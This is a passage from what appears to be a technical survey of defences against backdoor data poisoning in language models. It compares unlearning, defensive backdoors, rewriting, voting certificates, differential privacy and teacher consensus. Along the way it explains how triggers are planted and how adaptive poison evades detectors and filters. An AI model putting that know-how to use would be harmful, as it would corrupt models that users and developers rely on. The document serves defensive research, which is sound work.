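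3. Record how the hidden state changes from each layer to the next, and divide the largest singular value of these changes by the sum of all of them. A high share means that one direction dominates, which may be the trigger's effect.
4. Put both scores on a common scale and take a weighted average. Flag the input if the result exceeds a threshold that about 5% of clean examples would exceed.
5. Freeze the backdoored model as a "teacher" and train a LoRA correction on a copy, the "student".

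The student's loss is

L = −λ₁ KL(student ‖ teacher) + λ₂ CE

The KL divergence measures how much the two models' predictions differ on flagged inputs, and the minus sign makes training increase this difference. CE, the ordinary loss on clean examples, preserves the model's accuracy, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

The tests on film reviews covered four models and four kinds of trigger, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The ASR ended below 6% in all 16 combinations. With a syntactic trigger on BERT, the detector missed 44% of the triggered inputs, but the ASR still fell to 5%. A filter that missed 44% of the poison would probably have left the backdoor in place. Unlearning can work despite such misses because the flagged and missed inputs share a trigger, so weakening the trigger's effect on the flagged inputs also weakens it on the missed ones.

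However, an ASR of 5% for syntax is suspiciously low, since even the perfect filter in the tests by Cui and colleagues left 32%. One possible explanation is that DUP's loss rewards the student for disagreeing with the teacher, whether or not the student is right. If the teacher labels every triggered review "positive", the student can learn to label every triggered review "negative". The ASR would then be zero if it were measured, as usual, only on reviews that are really negative, but triggered positive reviews would be misclassified. Hu, Ding and colleagues don't report accuracy on those reviews, so the repair might replace one backdoor with its opposite.

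Like filtering, DUP assumes that triggered inputs look different inside the model, and like limits on updates, it uses a low-rank correction. Its false alarms can do more harm than a filter's because the unlearning term pushes the model away from its answers to flagged inputs, and its answers to clean inputs are mostly correct. The detector flagged about 6% of clean inputs on average. Without the term for clean examples, the repaired model became unusable. When an adaptive attacker made poisoned inputs resemble clean ones inside BERT, the highest attack success rate rose from 6% to 12%.

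### P2P: a harmless backdoor on top of the harmful one

*P2P* leaves the poison in the data and adds the defender's own backdoor. If the task is to label reviews "negative" or "positive", the defender takes examples equal in number to 20% to 30% of the dataset, adds a fixed prompt to each, and changes their labels to "bad" and "good". The model trains on these together with the original data. When the model is in use, the defender puts the same prompt in front of every input and accepts only "bad" or "good" as an answer.

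The model learned from the attacker's examples to answer "negative" when the trigger appears, but "negative" is no longer a valid answer when the prompt is in place. For tasks with free-form answers, the defender adds a fixed prefix to the answers instead of changing labels.

On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, P2P cut the ASR of six attacks from nearly 100% to between 4% and 11%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 96%. The attacks poisoned 2% of the data, or 5% for the syntactic trigger. The moderate fitting of Zhu and colleagues left an ASR of 54% to 98% under the same attacks, so limiting the model's capacity was far less effective than redirecting its answers. On mathematics problems, P2P cut the ASR of two other models from between 85% and 94% to below 1%.

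Like a limit on updates, P2P needs no score or threshold for individual examples. But it depends on the model learning an additional rule, so it works better when the model has more capacity to learn. In the experiments, the ASR fell and clean accuracy rose as the LoRA rank increased. Combining P2P with a very tight limit on updates might therefore make P2P less effective.

P2P may also need clean data. The paper describes reserved samples that a language model could generate or the defender could collect online, but its algorithm draws them from the untrusted dataset. If 2% of that dataset is poisoned, a random subset of 2,500 examples would contain about 50 poisoned ones. Adding the prompt to those examples and changing their label from "negative" to "bad" would teach the model to answer "bad" whenever both the prompt and the attacker's trigger appear. The paper lists the reserved samples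 as a possible security risk. Its proof that the ASR tends to zero assumes that a fully trained model always uses the new labels and never gives the attacker's target in its new form, which is nearly the same as assuming that the defence works.

The attacker's backdoor probably stays in the weights as well. Anyone who ran the model without the prompt could set it off.

### MB-Defense: merge the backdoors, then break them

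In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) also plant backdoors of their own, but then train the model to ignore them. They hope the attacker's backdoor will disappear along with the defensive ones.

In the first stage, the defender invents four triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", and pairs each with a string of random words as the answer. Each trigger replaces 1% of the training examples. The model then trains on everything, including the attacker's poison. Kim and Lee found that the backdoors partly merged. A defensive trigger sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's random words.

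The second stage uses 128 clean examples, few enough for someone to check by hand. The defender puts each defensive trigger into them and trains with the loss

L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

Here x and y are the clean instruction and its proper answer, x_d is the instruction with a defensive trigger, and y_d is the random answer. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and σ is a function that rises smoothly towards 1. The second term gets smaller as the proper answer becomes more likely than the random one. The attacker's trigger doesn't appear in this stage, so this stage can affect the attacker's backdoor only through what the backdoors share.

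Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of 52,000 instructions to make models insult users or refuse to answer. They tested all 32 combinations of four models, four kinds of trigger and these two behaviours. After MB-Defense, the ASR was at most 3.7% in every combination. Fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples without the defensive triggers often failed. For example, it left an ASR of 94.5% for Llama-2-7B when a syntactic trigger was used to elicit insults.

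The number of defensive triggers matters a great deal. The table shows the ASR for Qwen3-1.7B when the attacker wants the model to produce insults. In the last column, the trigger is the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o, a commercial language model.

| Defensive triggers | Rare word | Syntax | Fixed sentence | GPT-4o style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7% | 44% | 96% | 94% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
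| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 79% | 82% | 97% | 39% |

With six triggers, the rare-word attack succeeded about eleven times as often as with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that so many triggers teach the model to give a special response to anything odd in the input. If so, the defence can make a backdoor easier to set off. Four triggers worked well on all four models, but the defender can't measure the ASR for an unknown trigger and so can't check whether four is the right number for a new model or dataset. The defender could partly check this by planting an extra trigger and leaving it out of the second stage.

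Like limits on updates, MB-Defense trains on all the data and doesn't look for poison, but it doesn't restrict the size or direction of the update. It adds the requirements that the defender have a small clean dataset and be willing to plant backdoors deliberately. Some trace of the attacker's backdoor may also remain. Qwen3-8B's average attention to the trigger word "cf", meaning the weight it gave that word when processing the others, fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they haven't tested several attackers' triggers at once.

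Another defence, inoculation prompting, adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples and leaves it out when the model is in use (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026). *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this greatly weakened a backdoor when the prompt mentioned "an unusual token", even without naming the trigger. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger at all worked much less well. A plausible reason is that the prompt already makes the poisoned answer likely, so the example produces a smaller gradient and training does less to teach the model the trigger. The risk is similar to that of MB-Defense, because inoculation prompts can themselves create surprising backdoors, according to earlier evidence cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026).

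### Rewriting every example

A defender can also change the poison before training. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) have a language model rewrite every training example, whether or not it looks suspicious. For each example, the defender finds the three most similar texts in a benign collection, then gives the model these texts, the original example and an instruction to remove anything malicious. The defender then fine-tunes on the rewritten dataset. Halloran and Bhatt call this open-book rewriting, as opposed to closed-book rewriting, which leaves out the benign texts.

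The tests covered four models and five attacks that used inserted words or phrases to unlock harmful answers. Half of the 800 training examples were poisoned, a far larger share than in most of the other experiments. The average attack success rate was 74.6% without a defence, 40.2% with closed-book rewriting and 30.7% with open-book rewriting. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewriting alone, and the benign texts added about ten percentage points. Any reply other than a refusal counted as a success, so some of the remaining 30.7% may reflect a general weakening of refusals rather than the trigger.

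Halloran and Bhatt also prove that open-book rewriting is more likely than closed-book rewriting to produce a benign text. They suppose that the rewriter is in one of two hidden states, benign (B) or malicious (M), and that the context affects its output only by changing the probability of each state. If s is the instruction, x the example and b the retrieved texts, Bayes' theorem gives

p(B | s, b, x) / p(M | s, b, x) = [p(b | B) / p(b | M)] × [p(B | s, x) / p(M | s, x)]

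Because the texts come from a benign collection, the proof assumes the first ratio on the right is greater than 1. If the odds of the benign state were 3 to 1 without the texts and the ratio were 2, the odds would become 6 to 1, and the probability would rise from 75% to about 86%.

This requires the collection to be benign and a language model to behave like a mixture of two states. The formula also treats the retrieved texts as independent of the example once the state is known, although the defender chose them because they resemble the example. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem only compares two kinds of rewriting and doesn't establish how much poison either one leaves or whether the fine-tuned model will have a backdoor.

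Rewriting works on the data and leaves training unrestricted, as a filter does, but it treats all examples alike, as a limit on updates does, so recall and precision don't apply to it. Its particular risk is damage to clean examples. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean set of instructions, the fine-tuned models did as well as before or up to 2.4 points better on average over seven general benchmarks. But those benchmarks don't measure whether a model learned the details of its training data. In the backdoor tests, the rewriter was told to be terse and could produce at most 256 tokens per example, so a long contract or a detailed medical answer might lose much of what made it useful for training.

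Telling the rewriter to remove malicious content also does little against poison that is false but looks harmless, such as "The answer is Quito" in the "Quartz ledger" dataset. The rewriter might drop the odd phrase before the question, which would leave a few wrong answers with no trigger, or it might keep both the phrase and the wrong answer, which would preserve the backdoor.

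## What each approach can guarantee

A claim that a defence works may rest on a test result, a conditional guarantee or a certificate. A test result shows that the defence stopped the attacks it was tested on. A conditional guarantee is a proof that the defence stops any attack whose poison has a stated property. A certificate is a proof that the defence works against up to n poisoned examples, whatever they contain.

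Nearly all the evidence for filters and for limits on updates comes from tests, such as *GradSentry*'s perfect recall in 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Even if those 16 were a random sample of what a defender will face, the true failure rate could be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. But attackers don't choose at random, and one who knows the defence will look for poison that it handles badly.

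Tran and colleagues proved that their outlier score separates poisoned images from clean ones if the average representations of the two groups meet a certain condition. A defender can't check this condition, because calculating the two averages requires knowing which images are poisoned.

### Why a detector needs an assumption

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested their own version of that outlier filter against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In three of them, the retrained network still classified only 13% to 31% of triggered images correctly, compared with about 85% of ordinary ones. They argue that every detector fails against some attacks, because a trigger is a feature of the data and nothing in the data marks it as malicious.

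Their evidence consists of examples. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection, without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can similarly make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", even though nobody tampered with its training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* likewise reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

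The same ambiguity exists in text. A company might deliberately include 20 examples in which "In brief:" comes before the question and the answer is a single word. Like the "Quartz ledger" examples, these are rare, share a phrase and differ consistently from the rest of the data. Only the company's intentions distinguish this instruction from a backdoor trigger, and the dataset doesn't record those intentions.

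This argument explains why each defence fails where it does, though it is not a formal impossibility theorem. Outlier filters assume that poisoned examples are represented differently inside the model from clean ones. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker can try to violate whichever assumption the defender relies on.

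Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder to violate, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with that feature after training on exactly k others that have it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

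or how much one more such example changes the model. A backdoor that works must be strong at some point, because the model ignores the trigger when k is zero and obeys it when k is large. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

Under this assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. The proof also requires an accurate linear estimate of how each training example affects each prediction. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, and setting it up requires knowing how many examples are poisoned. They therefore used an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover. The search worked well in all eight tests, with accuracy on triggered images at 83% to 85%, but they trained 100,000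 models for each test to obtain the estimates.

The assumption failed in one test with 5% poison. Each of the 100,000 models trained on a random half of the data. That half contained so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. But the researchers diagnosed it by measuring the strength of a backdoor they had planted, which a defender couldn't do.

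### Spare capacity

If a backdoor is an extra rule learned on top of the real task, a model without the capacity to learn extra rules should be safe. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a version of this for binary classifiers.

For example, suppose a classifier takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and answers "positive" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. In ordinary inputs, x₂ is always zero and the sign of x₁ gives the right answer, so w₂ can take any value without affecting accuracy. An attacker adds examples such as (−1, 3) with the label "positive". The weights (1, 1) fit these examples, because −1 + 3 = 2, and still classify every ordinary input correctly. A model with only w₁ could not fit both the ordinary examples and the attacker's.

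Manoj and Blum call this room the memorisation capacity, defined as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data. For a linear classifier with d input features, the capacity is at least d − s if ordinary data varies in only s dimensions.

A successful backdoor exists if the capacity is at least one, counting only sets that the attacker's triggers can produce. The number of poisoned examples it needs depends on the complexity of the model class, not on the number of clean examples, so with enough clean data the poisoning rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor can succeed. Both results assume that the trigger doesn't change the correct label and that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training data. Stopping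 training early breaks the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover defences that limit the number of epochs.

This is the best theoretical argument for limiting what a model can learn, because a limit that removed all the spare capacity would be a complete defence. But no one has shown that low rank or a trusted subspace removes all of a language model's spare capacity. Polly's subspace left room for at least one backdoor, which succeeded 85% of the time.

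Manoj and Blum also prove that limiting the size of the weights can expose poisoned data. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the clean data with a margin of γ, and the trigger moves each input by no more than γ. If the defender limits the length of the weight vector to 1/γ, the classifier can still fit clean data with zero loss, but not a dataset with enough poison. A loss above zero therefore reveals the tampering. Polly's suggestion of watching for a high training loss relies on the same idea but has no proof. Manoj and Blum's proof assumes that a classifier can fit the clean data perfectly, but real instruction data contains mistakes and matters of opinion.

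### Filtering and robust learning are closely linked

Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, finding poisoned data and learning safely despite it are nearly equivalent problems, so the two approaches may be less distinct than they seem.

Filtering lets a defender learn a classifier that resists every permitted trigger if three conditions hold: at most a third of the data is poisoned, the filter keeps almost all the clean examples, and some classifier can fit the filtered data even when the defender applies every permitted trigger to it. Conversely, a defender can turn a learning method that tolerates a given share of poison into a filter for datasets with half that share, up to one example in six. Intuitively, a robust classifier's predictions won't match the false labels, so the defender can delete the examples it gets wrong.

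In this setting, a proof that a restricted form of training resists every permitted trigger would also provide a way to filter the data. Restricting training therefore doesn't fully avoid the difficulty of detecting poisoned data, even if the method never flags an example.

The assumptions limit how far the equivalence carries over to language models. The defender must know the full set of permitted triggers and be able to train against all of them at once. That might be realistic for small changes to an image's pixels, but it isn't for text, where a trigger can be a phrase, a style or a topic. The equivalence also applies only to defences that protect against every permitted trigger, so a limit on what a model learns doesn't necessarily provide a filter if it stops only some backdoors.

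### When the attacker runs the training

The strongest impossibility results concern a more powerful attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers a malicious trainer who can deliver a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Anyone with the trainer's secret key can slightly change any input so that the model misclassifies it. Even proof that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the trainer can plant one through the random numbers the algorithm uses.

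Here the attacker controls the training as well as the data, so the result applies to someone who outsources fine-tuning or downloads a finished model. It doesn't show that poisoned examples will always escape a defender who runs the training using their own random numbers.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also let the attacker change the model directly. The attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger while keeping it the same on almost all other inputs, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when given it as an input. Whether a defender with unlimited computing time can succeed depends essentially on how complex the class of possible functions is. They prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that no defender with limited computing time can succeed for every function that a circuit of reasonable size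 can compute.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certificate must hold whatever the poison looks like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) achieves this by limiting how many models each example can affect. The defender splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and takes the models' most common answer. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each example to a shard using only that example's content, so adding poison can't move clean examples between shards. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi fix the order of the data and the random seeds.

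Adding or removing one example then changes one shard, and so at most one vote. Suppose 51 models vote 39 to 12. In the worst case, each added example turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which reduces the gap of 27 by two. After 13 such changes the vote is 26 to 25, and the winner stays ahead. A fourteenth could make it 25 to 26. In general, if the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the certificate covers

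n = ⌊(v₁ − v₂) / 2⌋

added or removed examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the runner-up, the defender subtracts one from the gap first.

Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, and the old and new versions may belong to different shards. A vote of 39 to 12 therefore holds against up to 13 added examples but only six altered ones.

The proof holds even if the voting models were trained on poisoned data. If no set of 13 changes to the current dataset could change the answer, then removing up to 13 poisoned examples couldn't change it either. The defender therefore gets the same answer that clean data would have given, though that answer may still be wrong.

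Poisoned examples can weaken the certificate without changing the answer. Suppose an attacker adds the 20 "Quartz ledger" pairs to a dataset on which all 51 models would otherwise agree. If each pair lands in a different shard and switches its model's vote to the attacker's answer, the vote becomes 31 to 20. The right answer still wins, but from that vote the defender can certify it against only five added examples.

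A certificate can't exceed half the number of shards, so adding shards raises the largest possible certificate but leaves each model less data to learn from. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 pictures. The last column gives the largest number of added or removed training examples for which at least half the test images are guaranteed to keep a correct answer.

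| Dataset | Shards | Examples per shard | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

Nine examples are a tiny share of 50,000, and Tran and colleagues tested with 250 poisoned images. Khaddaj and colleagues trace the weakness to an assumption about clean data. Voting works well if the features that matter for the task appear in many examples, so that every shard contains enough of them. But much of what a good model learns appears in only a few examples, so voting tends to discard it along with the poison.

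Pretraining could help a great deal. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can change only labels, in which all the models share features learned from the unlabelled images. With 1,000 shards, it reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels. It doesn't protect against triggers, because it assumes the inputs are unaltered. But a language model also has useful features before fine-tuning begins, so a shard of 50 or 100 examples may be enough to teach it a task.

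*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several models on each example in a planned pattern, which makes better use of the data and can enlarge the certificate. Further gains from such designs may be small. If a model needs m examples to learn a task, a defender can split N examples into N/m shards and withstand roughly N/(2m) poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can improve on partitioning by more than a constant factor, given the most data-efficient learner. A defender who wanted a much larger certificate would then need a model that learns from fewer examples.

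### What a vote guarantees about triggers

Each certificate covers one input, which can contain a trigger. If the 51 models vote 39 to 12 on a question that begins with "Quartz ledger:", a defender who doesn't know that the phrase is a trigger can still be sure that 13 or fewer added examples did not change the answer.

However, the certificate guarantees only the answer that a model trained on clean data would have given. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, this protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. Syntactic triggers can succeed even without it, as Cui and colleagues' results with a perfect filter showed.

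The defender also can't know in advance how many triggered inputs will get a certificate. Certified accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't predict this, because a trigger such as a strange phrase or an old-fashioned style may divide the models even if none of them was trained on poisoned data. The defender would have to check the vote on each input as it arrives and decide what to do when the vote is close, such as passing the input to a person.

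### Why voting is harder with free text

Models' votes are more likely to agree when there are few possible answers. If 51 models label a review, they choose between "positive" and "negative", but if they write advice, they may give 51 good answers in different words. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) estimates that a 100-token answer has about 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible versions with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

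The models can instead vote on one token at a time. Each model sees the prompt and the tokens chosen so far, and the most popular next token is added to the answer. Changing a token alters the context for every later vote, so the certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it. If four tokens have certificates of 9, 8, 2 and 7, the passage has a certificate of 2.

A guarantee that no token will change is also stricter than most users need. They can tolerate poison that makes an answer start with "First" instead of "You", as long as it can't make the answer recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability (the text stays exactly the same) from validity (the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text).

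Suppose 19 models vote on the first token of an answer, with 12 votes for "You", seven for "First" and none for "Sure". Changing three votes from "You" to "First" puts "First" ahead by 10 to 9, so the certificate for stability is 2. To make "Sure" win, the attacker must change seven votes, six from "You" and one from "First", which gives "Sure" seven votes and leaves the other two with six each. After six changes, "Sure" has only six votes and at least one rival has at least seven, so the certificate against "Sure" is 6.

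Their best result comes from a task close to classification, in which they fine-tuned a small open model to choose among 150 software tools, using 50,000 examples split into 500 shards of 100. The median certificate against a switch to another valid tool call was 249 poisoned examples, or about 0.5% of the training data. The theoretical maximum was 250. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds, because the models ran one after another.

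Free text was much harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models on human preferences between pairs of answers, with 20 shards for each model. Basic voting certified about the first six tokens against one added or removed example, but less than one token on average against nine. The certificates for validity covered more, with 20 to 25 tokens of a given harmful answer against one change and 8 or 9 tokens against nine. If the attacker had to maintain the harmful behaviour over a whole batch of prompts with the same nine changes, these certificates could cover at least 21 tokens.

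The guarantee is valid only if the defender specifies the harmful text beforehand. No one can list every wording, so an attacker may still be able to get the same dangerous advice in other words.

In the same paper's tests with 10% of the preference data poisoned, voting cut the attack success rate from as much as 49% to below 6% in every case. The paper's certificates don't cover that much poison, so another attack with the same poisoning rate might succeed more often. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open challenge. Their proofs apply to any single prompt, including one with a trigger, but not to the whole set of prompts in which an unknown trigger might appear.

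### Limiting the influence of each example

Voting limits how many models an example can affect, while differential privacy limits how much an example can affect a single model. Researchers developed differential privacy to stop models from revealing personal data, but the same limit also restricts poisoning.

Let M be a training procedure that involves chance, so that the same dataset can produce different models. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one added or removed example, and for any set S of possible models,

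P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A small ε means that one example can hardly change the probability of any outcome. The usual method caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to each training step.

To find the effect of k poisoned examples, start with the clean dataset and add them one at a time. Each addition multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so k additions multiply it by at most

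e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

With 10 poisoned examples and an ε of 0.1, the factor is e¹, or about 2.7. If a clean training run had a 1% chance of producing a model that gives the attacker's answer to a particular question containing the trigger, the poison could raise that chance to 2.7% at most. With an ε of 1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the bound on the same outcome would be 220. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound gives the defender no guarantee.

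A large factor can still be useful if the outcome is rare enough. Suppose clean training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that obeys a particular trigger more than half the time. Ten poisoned examples at an ε of 1 could raise that chance to about 2.2%. This guarantee covers the whole model's behaviour, while a vote covers only a single input. But the defender would have to justify the one-in-a-million figure, and testing it would take millions of training runs and knowledge of the trigger.

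Thirteen added examples cannot overturn the vote of 39 to 12, but 14 might, whereas the privacy bound weakens gradually with each added example. Many practical methods also allow a small extra probability, usually called δ, that the basic inequality does not cover. The contribution of δ also grows with k.

### Certified adaptation from a few examples

In some systems, a defender can limit the influence of an example without training any weights. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this for models such as CLIP, which places images and written descriptions in a shared space so that a picture of a dog is close to the words "a photo of a dog". To build a classifier, a user provides a few labelled pictures of each class. The system compares a new picture with these examples and with the name of each class, then chooses the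 closest class.

To limit the effect of poisoned examples, the method drops the largest and smallest distances within each class before averaging. Suppose the distances from a new picture to five examples of a class are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Without the two extremes, the average is 0.4. If an attacker replaces the closest example with one at a distance of 2, the method drops the 2 and the 0.3, and the average rises to 0.6. An ordinary average would have risen from 0.44 to 0.82. Replacing any one of the five examples can't raise the trimmed average above 0.6.

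The method calculates the highest and lowest score each class could have. It certifies a prediction if the winning class stays closest however the attacker divides the poison among the classes. On a set of ImageNet pictures, 92% of predictions were both correct and certified against three arbitrarily altered examples, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. The class names help because the attacker can't change them.

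This certificate applies to any picture, with or without a trigger, but it assumes that the original model is clean. It also works only for classification, because it measures distances to a short list of classes, which a model that answers customers' questions doesn't have.

### Agreement between teachers

For free text, agreement between models can also help without a certificate. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate teacher model on each of several datasets that different suppliers have collected for the same task. The teachers jointly write new answers to all the training prompts, and a fresh student model trains on those answers.

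In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and these values are then rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose one teacher gives "Eagle" 89%, "Topaz" 1% and "The" 10%, while another gives "Eagle" 1%, "Topaz" 89% and "The" 10%. The lowest values are 1%, 1% and 10%, so "The" ends up with a probability of 83%. Averaging would give "Eagle" and "Topaz" 45% each.

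Narang and colleagues also prove that a common alternative, penalising a model during training for drifting away from a set of reference models, doesn't require those models to agree. On its own, the penalty leads to a kind of average. If one of two reference models gives a token a probability of 1% and the other gives it 41%, one form of the penalty leads the trained model to give it 21%. A defender who uses this penalty can therefore still pass on a behaviour that only one reference model has.

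In a test with two suppliers, both datasets taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught it to use a different odd prefix. The student ended with the joke in 94% of 320 answers and never used either prefix. In another test, four teachers all learned to identify what users wanted, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. With a stricter rule that accepts only changes all the teachers share, the student gave bad advice in at most 5% of 80 answers.

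These results depend on the defender knowing which examples came from which supplier, and on more suppliers teaching the useful behaviour than any harmful one. When the researchers required only three of the four teachers to agree, the number of bad answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one badly trained teacher to 13 with two and 36 with three. An attacker could create a harmful majority by posing as several suppliers. Narang and colleagues haven't tested suppliers who adapt their data to the consensus rule.

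The method allows for a supplier poisoning every example it provides, which would exceed the limit of a certificate that counts poisoned examples. In principle, a defender could treat each supplier's data as one shard and take a vote among models trained on each shard. If five suppliers' models all gave the same answer, it would be certified against two bad suppliers, by the same arithmetic as before. The experiments didn't test triggers, but the method should suit them, since a teacher that has never seen "Quartz ledger:" hasn't learned to agree with a wrong guess after it.

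### Why a limit on updates isn't a guarantee

Restricting updates to low rank or a trusted subspace gives no certificate of this kind, and Polly claims none. Both methods limit the form of the total update, whereas the proofs for voting and differential privacy rely on limiting how much any one example can affect the result. Even at rank one or in a 128-dimensional subspace, a few poisoned examples with large gradients can determine which of the permitted models training produces. A proof would have to show that no permitted model contains a backdoor, or that a small number of examples can't steer training to one that does.

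However, restricting the update could reduce how much a certificate interferes with learning. Differential privacy adds noise to every number that training changes, and noise of typical size σ in each of n numbers has a total length of about σ√n. That is 4,096σ for a full matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 181σ for a rank-4 correction, and about 11σ for Polly's 128 coordinates. The maximum length of each example's gradient can be the same in all three cases, so the noise obscures less of the training signal when fewer numbers can change. The guarantee would still come from the noise and the cap on each gradient.

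## How each approach copes with triggers it has never seen

Without a certificate, a defender has to rely on tests, and researchers can only test the triggers they think of. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. Over 73% of the papers evaluated their defence on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST's handwritten digits, and most used five attacks or fewer. The five most frequently used attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, and most of the triggers were easy to see.

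Abad and colleagues also ran 15 image defences themselves, using the settings in each developer's published code. Tran and colleagues' outlier filter had removed the backdoor almost completely on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels instead of ten, the average ASR after filtering was 41% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and 95% when 20% was. Metasift, a defence that works before training, kept the ASR below 1% on ImageNet with an accuracy of about 71%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 13% or less. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably understate how well some defences work, and none of the models processed language, but success on one dataset still did not reliably predict success on another.

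A trigger can be new to a defence in several ways. It may be a new phrase of a familiar kind, or it may have no fixed wording. The attacker may also use very few poisoned examples, use a trigger that appears in none of them, or design the poison to evade the defence.

### A new phrase of a familiar kind

If an attacker writes "Copper almanac:" instead of "Quartz ledger:", little changes for either approach. *GradSentry* scores the shape of a gradient and RFTC compares answers, so neither filter has to be given the phrase. Both filters work only if the new examples differ from clean ones in the same way as the old examples did. A limit on updates works only if the model learns the new phrase as late, or with as much difficulty, as the old one. Both conditions should hold when one short, odd phrase replaces another.

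A filter that looks for a single group of poisoned examples has more trouble when a dataset contains several trigger phrases. GraCeFul's results on translation suggest that it caught some variants of a trigger and missed others entirely. Splitting the poison among several phrases might even help a defence that limits what the model can learn, because the model then sees fewer examples of each phrase.

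### Triggers with no fixed wording

Style and syntax triggers are spread over the whole input, and filters have worked better against them so far. *GradSentry* caught every example with a Bible-style trigger, whereas the learning limits that Zhu and colleagues tried left much of the style backdoor in place. However, *GradSentry* may have detected the poisoned answers' invitation to click rather than the style.

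A topic is an even looser trigger, since two questions on the same topic may share no phrase or sentence structure. In experiments for their survey, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 1 to 4 billion weights on 52,000 instructions, 1% of them poisoned. Any mention of the programming language Python was meant to make the models add a particular harmless line of code to their answers. They did so in 64% to 72% of answers about Python and in at most 1.5% of answers about comparable topics.

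In another test, the poison was supposed to make answers about a well-known politician negative. About 70% of the answers became positive instead, and none became negative. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model they used wrote the poisoned answers in the wrong tone. The backdoor still depended on the topic, but a reviewer who searched the data for hostile remarks about the politician would have been looking for the wrong kind of remark.

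Topic triggers make filtering harder because a normal dataset also contains clean examples about Python, so a filter has to find something unusual in the answers. Limits rely on the trigger being harder to learn than the task, which is less certain for topic triggers because a pretrained model already distinguishes questions about Python from other questions. In the rank-one correction b(a · x), training only has to align a with an existing feature and b with the attacker's answer. This is an inference from how the correction works, but a limited update may learn a trigger based on an input's meaning more easily than a string the model has never seen.

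### A few dozen examples can be enough

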